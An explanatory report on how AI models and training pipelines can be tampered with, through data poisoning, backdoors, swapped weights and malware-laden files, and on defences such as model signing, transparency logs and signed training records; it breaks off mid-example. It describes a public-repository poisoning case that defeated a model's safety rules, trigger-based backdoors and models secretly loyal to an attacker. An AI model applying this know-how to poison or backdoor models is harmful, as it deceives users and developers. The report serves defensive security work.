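# Checking AI models and training pipelines for criminal tampering

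## How a model is made and where it can be tampered with

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant is a very large set of numbers called model weights. A training program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's output comes close to the examples in its training data. The finished weights then determine how the model behaves. A person who can alter the data, the training program, the stored weights or the machines can therefore alter the model, and its users may never find out.

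In information security, integrity means freedom from secret or unauthorised changes of this sort. It is one of the field's three standard aims, alongside confidentiality (keeping private things private) and availability (keeping a system running). In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity has had too little attention. Companies work to prevent outages because they lose money immediately, and the theft of weights has been studied in detail, but Banerjee and Aarne find no comparable framework for tampering. Existing checks examine different parts of the training pipeline, meaning the data, code, machines, accounts and people that turn raw data into a released model.

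### From raw data to a running service

Work on a large model begins with collecting text, code and images, much of it from the public web. An attacker can tamper with this stage without any access to the developer, by publishing a web page or public code repository that the developer's crawler, a program that copies pages in bulk, may pick up. Placing examples in training data to make a model learn something its developer did not intend is called data poisoning. For instance, a fraudster who slips mislabelled transactions into a bank's training data might teach the bank's fraud detector to let similar payments through. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the language model DeepSeek R1 learned from it a way around its own safety rules. They also point out that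 such an outsider has little control, because the planted text may not survive filtering, may never enter the training set, and may not have the intended effect if it does.

The developer next removes duplicates, filters out junk, adds labels and decides how much of each source to use. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry body, gives the example of a mixture with 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Changing those proportions changes the model without altering any document. The people who can reach the data at this stage include labelling contractors, anyone with write access to the storage, and whoever maintains the software packages that the cleaning tools depend on. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, adds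 that developers track dataset versions much less carefully than code. The contents of a dataset often change through cleaning and copying while its version number stays the same, and having people review every change would cost too much, so a deliberate alteration could go unnoticed among the many innocent ones.

Pre-training follows, in which the model learns general patterns from the whole collection. The exposed parts are now the training code, the settings, the machines, and the frameworks (large shared libraries such as PyTorch) that do the arithmetic. The developer's engineers can reach all of these, and so can an intruder using an engineer's password. The people who write the frameworks can reach only the frameworks, but they can do so from outside. Ordinary software is usually built by a script that turns source code into a finished program through fixed steps. Chaudhuri and colleagues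 describe training as much looser, often a series of improvised steps spread over several systems with no central record. Because restarting a run is so expensive, many training libraries let engineers add new data or code while it is under way. During the run, the training program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. If the run fails, engineers resume from the last checkpoint, and any alteration to that file carries over into everything trained afterwards.

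Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but doesn't teach it to respond well to users. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, shapes its behaviour with smaller sets of chosen examples and with people's ratings of its answers. Most of this material is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker would normally need inside access to poison it. The exception is public feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, when the developer trains on it. They also suspect that developers vet these datasets less strictly than web data, because developers expect outsiders to poison the web and underestimate the threat from their own staff. Banerjee and Aarne offer no measurements to support this. Organisations other than the original developer also fine-tune models. A hospital or start-up, for example, may adapt a general model to one task, and anything the original developer put into the weights carries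 over.

The weights sit in storage between these stages, and different teams usually handle different stages. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that a wrongly set permission could let a malicious insider alter the stored weights and affect every application built on them. Developers also convert models between file formats, or shrink them to run on cheaper hardware by storing each weight with less precision, which is called quantisation. Every conversion produces a new file, and an attacker could also change the software that performs it.

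Many developers then publish the model on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models and datasets. The download is typically a folder holding the weights, configuration files and often a chat template, which is a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The publisher can change any of these files, and so can anyone who steals the publisher's password or breaks into the hub. A stranger can also fine-tune a well-known model on poisoned data and upload the result under a new name. Finally, an operator loads the model onto servers, adds standing instructions and filters, and opens it to customers. The operator's administrators, or an intruder with their privileges, could then run different weights from the ones the company approved.

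### Why a changed file shows and a changed behaviour does not

Detecting a changed file is an old problem that hashes and digital signatures solve well. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. If someone alters one byte in a weights file of several hundred gigabytes, the recomputed hash no longer matches the one the developer recorded. A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that shows the key's holder vouched for a particular hash. A hospital that downloads a diagnostic model can use the developer's public key, which anyone may have, to confirm that the developer signed exactly the file it received.

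Comparing hashes requires an earlier hash that the checker trusts. Banerjee and Aarne note that there is no stable hash to compare against during training, because the weights normally change at every step. Poisoned data is a worse problem because it corrupts the model before the file is finished. The developer then unknowingly hashes and signs a poisoned model, so later comparisons with that hash do not reveal the poisoning.

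One would then have to notice the change in the model's behaviour. This is easy if the model has become worse at arithmetic or slants every answer about a political party, because repeated questioning will reveal it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to an input or circumstance the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it meets a certain visual marker and then fails to engage. In a coding assistant, the trigger might be an unusual variable name.

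If a trigger is a string of ten lower-case letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four and a half years to try them all. That covers only one simple form of trigger, and the tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared. Sensible testers do not search blindly like this, but the size of the search explains why ordinary testing offers so little assurance. Chaudhuri and colleagues make the more general point that engineers can take a conventional program apart and work out what it does, whereas nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights, and testing covers a small fraction of the possible inputs.

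There is also no fixed standard of correct behaviour to test a model against. Any difference between a file and its original is a warning, but a new model is supposed to differ from the last one, and its developer cannot state in advance how it should answer every question.

Banerjee and Aarne consider crude damage to the weights, such as setting them to zero or adding random noise, fairly easy to spot because the model's measured error jumps compared with earlier checkpoints. The Coalition for Secure AI is less confident, and says that changes to a few weights might have little visible effect until they reach some critical point. If the developer hashed the checkpoint before the attacker got to it, rechecking the hash would reveal either kind of change.

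### Malware, swapped weights and altered learning

People use the phrase "malicious model" for several different things, and much confusion about the threat comes from running them together.

One form of tampering is to place malware in or beside a model file. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry instructions that the computer executes while it loads the file. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how an attacker can use this to take over the user's machine or copy its data. The model itself may still give good answers. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that several freely shared models of this type were discovered in 2023 and early 2024, and they recommend replacing pickle with the SafeTensors format. Security companies often say that such a file "installs a backdoor", meaning a way into the computer.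 A headline about a backdoored model can refer to this or to a backdoor in the model's learned behaviour, which is a different problem.

In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap attack, the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the legitimate one. The substitute can contain any behaviour the attacker managed to train, including a well-hidden backdoor. But the swap changes the weights file, so if the developer recorded the hash of the genuine weights, anyone who compares it with the file's hash before use will see that they don't match. Banerjee and Aarne regard this comparison, with signed checkpoints at each stage of development, as the most promising defence.

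An attacker can change what the model learns by altering its data, its training code or the ratings people give it. The developer's own training process then produces the bad weights. Because the files are the ones the developer made, the signature is valid, and a malware scan finds nothing.

Banerjee and Aarne also classify tampering by what the attacker wants. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers already measure performance constantly. Subversion ranges more widely in their account. A general political slant is at the mild end, and evaluators can find it by asking many questions on the subject. Basic backdoors come next, and researchers have already shown that these are feasible. "Secret loyalties" are at the far end, where a model would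 work for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the ability for this but may acquire it soon.

A criminal might use sabotage for extortion or to act on a grudge. Subversion would suit fraud, or making a coding assistant leave weaknesses in its customers' software for the attacker to use later. Subversion benefits the attacker only as long as nobody notices it.

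### Where criminal groups stand among attackers

The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out a widely used scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. The scale has five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and the definition of each class gives a rough ceiling for the operations in it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

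| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some professional security knowledge | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders have access but far fewer resources) |
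| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Well-known criminal hacking groups belong in OC3. But the classes describe operations, so the same group falls in OC2 when it attacks many targets at once without caring much which ones it breaches. A lone professional criminal is also in OC2. RAND treats the classes as points along a continuum. Its experts estimate that eight of the 38 attack methods it lists are likely feasible only for OC4 and OC5. That limit on criminals may not last, since *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk*,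 a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that methods once reserved for state hackers are now common among criminals.

RAND's OC3 category groups an outside gang that has money but no access with a disgruntled employee who has access but little money. It does so because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. For tampering, the difference between them is large, because the employee may already be able to edit a fine-tuning dataset, while the gang would first have to break in. RAND also lists bribery as a method of attack, which would let the gang use its money to get the employee's access.

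RAND's report covers only the stealing, copying or mimicking of weights. It treats integrity as important but outside its scope, and leaves training data poisoning off its list because poisoning is unlikely to help a thief. Its class definitions apply reasonably well to tampering, since they only measure people, time, money and access, but its estimates of which attacks are feasible apply less well. RAND counts the large size of frontier weights as an advantage for the defender, because terabytes are hard to copy out unnoticed, but an attacker who only wants to alter a file doesn't need to copy anything out. Poisoning public data requires no break-in, so even an OC1 amateur can try it, though with the poor control over the outcome that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

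Criminals may not want to do any of this, even if they can. Banerjee and Aarne name states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations as the likely attackers. They leave out financially motivated groups because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort.

### Four views on what to check

Specialists broadly agree on this map of the pipeline but differ over where a defender should spend money first. One approach is to check the finished file. Developers would sign their models and users would verify the signature before loading them, which is cheap and gives a definite answer. A second approach is to check how the model was made, on the view that a signature on the finished file comes too late. Developers would keep provenance, a tamper-evident record of the data, code and earlier models that went into it. Chaudhuri and colleagues favour both approaches. Stricter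 versions of the second would have somebody re-run the training or prove mathematically that it took place as described. These checks quickly become more expensive, and Banerjee and Aarne expect major storage bottlenecks from keeping everything needed to reconstruct each step.

Others would search the training data for poisoned examples and test the finished model for hidden behaviour. This is the only approach aimed directly at a model that was compromised while it was being made. Banerjee and Aarne want much more of this work, but say the methods are underdeveloped.

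The remaining view is that ordinary security (passwords, permissions, software updates and staff training) should come before any special inspection of models, because criminals seek quick money and will take the easiest way in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lend this some support. The experts they consulted judged that attackers of every class, down to OC1, could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems and deceive employees. They studied the theft of research ideas, but a stolen password that lets an intruder read a dataset will often let the intruder change it too.

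Official advice has so far not ranked the defences against tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers poisoned data as one of its main risks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's notice of the guidance (2025) lists five measures: encryption, digital signatures, provenance tracking, secure storage and trusted infrastructure. A large developer may be able to use all five. A small company that downloads a model from a hub cannot inspect the training data or repeat the training, so it can rely only on what it learns from the file and from whoever published it.

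## The case for signing model files

Without a signature, a company that downloads a model cannot confirm that it came from the named publisher or that nobody altered the files on the way. Programmers had the same problem with downloaded software and solved much of it with digital signatures. In *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that model publishers should start signing their files soon.

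### The comparison with ordinary software

Adapting a general-purpose model costs much less than training one, so many organisations build on models from hubs such as Hugging Face. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and compares it to the collections of ready-made packages that programmers use.

Those collections gained their protections after damaging attacks. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. The response was Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that website owners can check for certificates they never requested. In 2020 intruders slipped malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds. That attack led to Sigstore, a service that open-source developers use to sign their software and record the signatures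 publicly.

Models have few such protections. A hub usually shows a model card, the publisher's own description of the model, but Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that the publisher can lie on it. They cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which an attacker could have used to upload files under other people's names. They also cite accounts that posed as well-known organisations. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) adds that nothing on the hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches the one that came out of training.

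Meiklejohn and colleagues respond to the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools change too fast to build on, and that any real protection would add too much overhead. They point to attacks that have already happened, argue that hubs can add signing before the training frameworks settle down, and measure the overhead. Most of the real attacks they list involve impersonation or malware, so the list supports checking who published a file more than it supports fears that criminals have changed what models learn. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer and co-author of the paper, also leads the main signing project, and much of the published case for signing comes from people who build the tools.

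### One signature for a whole folder

That project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Google (2025) announced the project's first stable release in April 2025, together with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The group later published the signature format as a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

1. The publisher runs a program that computes a hash for every file in the model's folder.
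2. The program writes the file names and their hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers every file on the list.
4. The publisher uploads the manifest and signature as one small extra file beside the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the user runs a program that checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the new list with the signed one.

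*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the format. Sigstore's documentation for the tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), gives the order of the checks in the last step.

If a publisher signed each file separately instead, somebody could combine files from different releases, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. Last year's settings and this year's weights would each carry a valid signature, even though the publisher never meant them to run together. Signing the whole manifest prevents this.

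Maruseac and colleagues want users to verify a model's signature each time the model arrives at a hub, a company puts it into an application, or somebody uses it as the starting point for another model. A company that fine-tunes a signed model produces new weights, which the old signature doesn't cover, so the company would have to sign the result itself.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

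Signing requires a secret key that somebody has to protect. Traditionally, a publisher keeps the same key for years, and anyone who copies it can sign in the publisher's name until the publisher notices and replaces it. Google says the average developer would not want to manage keys this way. OMS accepts traditional keys, but its makers recommend Sigstore as the default.

Sigstore ties a signature to an account. The publisher logs in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which issues a token confirming who has logged in. The signing program then makes a new pair of keys, one secret and one public, and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate linking the public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues. The program signs the manifest and no longer needs the secret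 key. A thief who finds the key the next day gains nothing from it, but one who takes over the account can request a new certificate. An automated training system can sign the same way with its own account.

A user may download the model a year after the certificate has expired, which is one reason Sigstore keeps a transparency log. This is a public record that accepts new entries but in which nobody can remove or alter old ones unnoticed. The signing program sends the signature and certificate to the log, and the entry's time shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. The publisher stores the log's receipt, called an inclusion proof, in the signature file.

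The receipt relies on a structure called a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the entire log. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. Proving that an entry is in the log requires only the neighbouring hashes on the path from the entry to the top. A log with a billion entries requires about 30, so a user can check the receipt without downloading the log.

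Publishers can also search the log for their own names and find signatures they never made. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had approved it. The log also makes it harder to secretly send one victim a special version of a model. Somebody able to sign as the publisher could still sign a second version and give it only to the victim, but that signature would be in the log for the publisher to find. Google's claim that such "split-view" attacks become impossible therefore seems too strong. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the aim as detecting misbehaviour rather than preventing it, which fits better.

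Detection depends on someone watching the log. In its documentation, Sigstore asks publishers to monitor the log for their own names, and the October 2025 version of that documentation described an automatic monitor as still in development.

### An example with five files

Suppose a firm called Harbour Imaging publishes a model that drafts X-ray reports, and a hospital wants to use it. The model comes in a folder of five files. The table uses short, invented hashes, whereas real ones usually have 64 characters.

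| File | What it holds | Hash in the signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | First half of the weights | 7c1e…a9 |
| weights-2.safetensors | Second half of the weights | 04bd…5f |
| config.json | Settings that describe the model's structure | e83a…12 |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for cutting text into pieces | 51f0…c7 |
| chat_template.jinja | Script that lays out a conversation | b296…3d |

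Harbour signs through Google with the account releases@harbour-imaging.example, which the hospital's contract names as the account to expect. If the hospital receives the folder intact, the tool prints "Verification succeeded".

If somebody alters a single byte in weights-2.safetensors, the manifest's signature is still valid, but the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but the signature would then no longer match the manifest, and verification would still fail. Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite model, deleted its config.json, ran the check again and got the error "Signature mismatch". The error did not identify the missing file, and an incomplete download would look the same as an attack.

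If somebody adds a script called helper.py to the folder, the five original files still match, but verification fails because the hospital's new list has six entries and the signed one has five. This is useful because a program might run an added script when it loads the model. However, harmless changes also cause failures. IBM, which signs its Granite models itself, tells users to make sure before verifying that they have not added, removed or modified any file.

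**A file was left out of the manifest.** Suppose Harbour listed only four files and forgot the chat template. If the hospital's program hashes the whole folder, it finds an unlisted file and verification fails, as it did with helper.py. If the program skips the template, verification succeeds, even if someone later changes the template. The OMS tool deliberately ignores files that Git, the version-control program, keeps for its own use, and IBM's instructions exclude two such items by name. These exclusions are sensible, but a user who relies on a signature needs to know which files it doesn't cover.

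According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), existing defences such as signed software packages rarely cover templates and settings. The paper considers an attacker who re-uploads a model with the same weights but alters the accompanying files. Under OMS, a publisher can sign the entire folder, which closes the gap for users who verify all of it.

**The signer is not the expected one.** An impostor alters the model, opens the account releases@harbor-imaging.example, which is one letter short of the real address, and signs the altered folder. Every hash matches and the signature is genuine. Verification fails only because the hospital specified a different account. This is why the user has to state both the account and the login service, for which there are no sensible defaults, according to Sigstore's documentation. The hospital has to get the right account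 name from a source the impostor does not control, because the altered model will pass if the hospital copies the name from the impostor's download page.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, describes two further cases. An attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. A server that only warns about unsigned models would then load the altered one, so Kliukovkin argues that a missing signature must block loading. An attacker could also substitute an older release, perhaps one with a known fault, and it would pass because Harbour had signed it. Kliukovkin proposes checking the model's name and, where possible, its version as well as the signer. His design leaves open how to make sure that a signed release is recent enough.

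### How long signing takes

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the signing of well-known open models on a large server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory.

| Model | Size of the folder | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes 21 seconds |

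Hashing took nearly all of the time for the large models. The signature itself, including the log entry, took about half a second whatever the model's size. The jump between the second and third rows occurs because the smaller models fit in the server's memory, where the program can read them very quickly, whereas it has to fetch much of the larger ones from disk. An organisation with a smaller server would see the jump at a smaller model size, and its times for the small models would probably be longer than those shown here.

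Even so, half an hour is short compared with the time it takes to train a model of that size, and the publisher signs only once per release. In a separate test, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed about 13 minutes to hash a one-terabyte file that had taken 69 minutes to save.

Users check a model more often than its publisher signs it, because a busy service may download the same model every time it starts another copy. Kliukovkin timed the hashing this requires on a 140 GB file that took 37 minutes to download. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the time. Hashing it after the download added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the server had to read everything from disk again. He did not time the signature check, but Meiklejohn and colleagues found that it takes around six milliseconds and needs no network connection. The added time is therefore a weak objection to signing,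 provided that engineers hash the file as it downloads.

### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company says that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and calls itself the first major hub to offer this. Signed models carry a "Signed" badge on their pages. An undated NVIDIA description of its security process says only that the company has "started signing" models and hopes eventually to cover all of them. That description may be older, but both sources indicate that NVIDIA already signs models.

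NVIDIA's catalogue carries a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. This confirms that NVIDIA published the copy, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA received the right files from Meta. NVIDIA's instructions also use the company's own certificate instead of Sigstore's short-lived ones, so users do not get the check against a public log.

IBM uses Sigstore to sign its Granite models, but describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

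It seems safest to count Kaggle, Google's model hub, as a trial as of July 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says in one place that the standard has been "integrated" into Kaggle, but elsewhere calls the work an experiment and a prototype. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025), written for HiddenLayer in the same month, also says that Google was "prototyping" it. In the prototype, an author uploads a model as usual, and the hub signs it automatically under the author's Kaggle identity, verifies the signature and displays the result. Signing takes the author almost no effort, but anyone who can log in as the author would get the signature too.

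Hugging Face has for some time let publishers sign their uploads with long-lived keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. The main public library of Python packages also offered optional signatures, but few developers used them and users could not verify many of those that existed, so its maintainers dropped the feature. Maven Central, the equivalent for the Java language, requires signatures before it will publish a package. Offering signatures as an option has not been enough for Hugging Face or the Python library, which supports the argument for making them automatic.

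In April 2025, Red Hat listed building OMS into Hugging Face among things to "imagine". Sigstore's launch announcement says that hubs and training frameworks can integrate the tool, so that a framework would sign a model whenever an engineer saved it. Both are proposals, but a publisher can already create an OMS signature on its own computer and upload it to any hub that accepts an extra file.

Verification has made less progress than signing. Kliukovkin finds that producers are adopting signing, but that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". For example, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's model-serving software automatically compares checksums, a simpler check that the files match expected values. To verify the signature, a customer has to identify the right version, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a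 separate tool. NVIDIA doesn't report how many customers do this.

Tools that enforce the check are at an early stage. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces one for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. The tool stops a program from starting if its model fails verification, but it only checks programs that an administrator has labelled for checking, and its makers describe it as alpha software. Kliukovkin has proposed building a similar check into KServe, a popular platform for serving models, but the project's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he wrote in July 2026.

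### Authentic and safe

The main objection to signing is that users want to know whether a model will do harm, but a valid signature shows only who vouched for its files. A developer can unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and a criminal can deliberately sign a backdoored one using a new account. Every check in the hospital example would succeed for a user who expected that account.

Supporters of signing accept that it does not rule out tampering before a model is signed. Google says users can trust a signed model, provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that users cannot learn from a signature what a model does or how its publisher made it. Pearcy gives the example of SolarWinds, where malicious updates went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid digital signature. Supporters also cite SolarWinds as a reason for signing,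 which is awkward because the attackers got in before the company signed the updates. The attack also suggests that signing can do some harm if people assume a signed file is safe.

Pearcy proposes scanning models for malicious code as well, and using the signature to confirm that a company deploys the same model it scanned. HiddenLayer sells a scanner, but the reasoning also applies to other tests. For example, a hospital that spends a month testing a model wants to know that the version on its servers is the one it tested. A signature still can't reveal hidden behaviour that the tests miss.

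Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files the original developer signed. Often somebody else made the copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can sign an altered file just as validly as an honest converter can sign a faithful one.

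Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised copies. None recorded the software build and processor settings used for the conversion, so an outsider could not repeat the conversion from the published record and compare the results. Better records might largely fix this. When Liu and Tsai supplied two kinds of missing information for a small sample, they recreated seven of eight quantised files exactly on one common type of processor.

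Supporters reply that signing helps after somebody discovers a bad model, because the signature ties the model to an account and the publisher cannot easily deny having released it. A company with customers and a reputation has a strong reason to avoid being linked to a bad model. A criminal who can abandon one free account and open another has much less reason to worry. Against such a criminal, signing helps mainly when users insist on a signer they already know, because the criminal then has to deceive or break into that signer. For the hospital, insisting on Harbour's signature narrows the people who could have altered the model from anyone who handled the files to those who can sign as Harbour.

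Signing also makes it easier to recall a bad release. Once investigators identify one, every user can compare hashes to check whether they have the same files, and anyone can search the public log for what else the same account has signed. Maruseac argues in OpenSSF's case study that if all claims about models were signed and tied to identities, people could inspect the whole supply chain immediately after an incident. Google and Sigstore both hope to automate much of that work.

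At present a recall would reach only exact copies, because quantised and fine-tuned versions have different hashes and the basic manifest does not list models that others built from the signed one. To find these versions, investigators would need signed statements about how each model was made, which OMS's developers plan to add.

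## The case for keeping signed records of training

A signature on a finished model file doesn't show how the model was made, so some specialists argue that users should trust a model only if there is a signed record of every step that produced it. The records would cover how the developer collected and labelled the data, each training run and each later conversion of the model. An attacker who altered something would then have to falsify a record too, or leave a detectable mismatch.

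In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes how the people who make a model can publish signed claims about it, while each user decides whose claims to believe. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature identifies who made it, and users can stop trusting that signer. A developer might claim that a file has a particular hash, that a particular process made it from particular inputs, or that it has some property, such as a certain test score. Signing the finished file supports only the claim about the hash.

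An insider could alter the weights after training ends but before the company publishes them, and a signature made at publication would then cover the altered version. CoSAI wants developers to sign each file as soon as it exists and again when they release it.

### What goes into a record

Developers can make signed training records with in-toto, an open-source framework for securing the steps of software production. An in-toto attestation is a statement about a file, identified by its hash, and is signed by whoever makes it. For a training run, the statement lists the input and output files. The project's owner can also sign a plan in advance, called a layout, that lists the expected steps, who may sign for each one, and which files should pass between them. Software can then compare the attestations with the plan.

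*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what the record of a training run should contain. The examples below show what Harbour Imaging, the invented X-ray company from the previous section, might write down.

| Part of the record | What Harbour might write down |
|---|---|
| Data | Name, version and hash of the X-ray collection, and the rule for sampling from it |
| Code | Exact version of the training scripts and settings files |
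| Software environment | Versions of the main libraries, and the hash of the software package in which the job ran |
| Training settings | How fast the weights change, how many scans the program processes at once, and the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices) |
| Hardware | Type of processor and version of its driver |
| The run | Start and end times, a hash of the logs and hashes of the finished weights |

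The record includes the hash of the finished weights, so nobody can pass it off as the record of a different model. Tan and colleagues propose that developers sign the record through Sigstore.

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, gathers this information into one inventory. Software companies already write bills of materials that list the packages inside a program, and the AI version adds datasets, earlier models and training details. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these additions.

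A bill of materials that the developer fills in by hand deserves no more trust than a model card. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier proposals in *AIBoMGen*. One tool they discuss, ALOHA, writes bills for models on Hugging Face from the information published with them. ALOHA doesn't observe the training, so it can't detect that a publisher swapped the model or left out a step. They also cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials.

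### A platform that keeps the record itself

AIBoMGen is a prototype platform from Ghent University and the Belgian research institute imec that creates training records itself instead of leaving this to the developer. An engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, where the engineer can't log in or run any code. When training ends, the platform hashes the inputs and outputs, writes an in-toto attestation, produces a bill of materials and signs both with its own key.

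Users then have to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. A user can ask the platform to check the bill and its attestation together, the attestation alone, a single file against its recorded hash, or every recorded file still in storage.

The researchers measured how much time this adds. A job with five passes through the data took 13.1 seconds to train and 0.39 seconds to document. With 100 passes, training took 230.8 seconds and documentation 0.38 seconds, so the added time fell from 3% of training time to less than 0.2%. These were small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Longer training doesn't increase the amount of data to hash, but a larger dataset or model does, so a large developer should expect documentation to take far more than 0.4 seconds.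 That would probably still be short compared with weeks of training, given that Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

The evidence on security is weaker. Vandendriessche and colleagues write in their summary that AIBoMGen "reliably detects unauthorized modifications", but their security evaluation lists possible attacks and a countermeasure for each. They don't report how often the platform caught real attempts. Comparing hashes would certainly reveal an altered file. It is less clear whether an attacker could escape from the container, exploit a fault in the interface or steal the signing key, and the researchers acknowledge all three possibilities.

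AIBoMGen also restricts what engineers can do. It currently handles only classification and regression (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers) on images and tables, using one training framework, so it can't be used to build a chatbot. Developers of large models change their code constantly and would find such a fixed procedure hard to accept. Other research projects allow more freedom by running training inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that can attest to the code it runs. Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided enclaves at first because enclaves require particular hardware and have had security flaws. The researchers may add them later so that engineers can run more of their own code.

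### Committing to a dataset

A record that names "version 4" of a dataset is of little use if somebody can edit version 4 unnoticed. Even a small edit can do harm. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings. When he changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car", the network mistook about 96% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

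Overall accuracy hardly moved because trucks made up less than 3% of the recordings. A model that got every truck wrong would lose less than 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the loss is similarly limited for any model and any rare category. The experiment is thin evidence because it comes from a single-author preprint and tested one small network. That network had only about 182 truck recordings to learn from, so the 48 altered labels affected about a quarter of them. The results also include a test with 192 altered truck labels, more than the stated number of truck recordings in the training data.

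A Merkle tree, the structure behind Sigstore's public log, can show which label in a dataset has changed and can be used to check one recording without hashing everything again. A single hash of the whole dataset would show only that a label had changed, and checking one recording would mean rehashing the whole dataset.

Suppose a dataset has eight recordings. A program hashes each one together with its name and label, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. Signing the root commits the developer to every recording and label in the dataset.

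Somebody now changes the label of recording 6 from "truck" to "car". The table uses short, invented hashes.

| Part of the tree | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| Recording 6 | 2b9d | f07a |
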